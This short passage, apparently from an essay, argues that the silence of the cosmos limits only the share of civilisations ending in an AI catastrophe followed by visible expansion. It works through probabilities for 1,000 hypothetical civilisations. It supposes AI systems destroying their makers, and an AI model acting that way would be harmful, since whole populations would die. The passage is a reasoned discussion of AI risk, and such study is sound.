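The claim that AI can't be the filter holds only for an AI that kills its makers and then spreads visibly. A war, an engineered disease or an AI that stays on its planet could in principle be a late filter.

The silence doesn't, in general, show that AI probably won't destroy us. It limits only $re$, the share of civilisations that end in an AI catastrophe followed by expansion, and only if there have been other civilisations. With 1,000 of them, the chance of silence falls below five per cent once $re$ exceeds 0.3 per cent. If every AI catastrophe led to expansion, $r$, the share of civilisations that end in an AI catastrophe, could hardly be higher than that. If only one catastrophe in 10,000 did, AI could have destroyed all 1,000 civilisations and the chance of silence would still be about 90 per cent.
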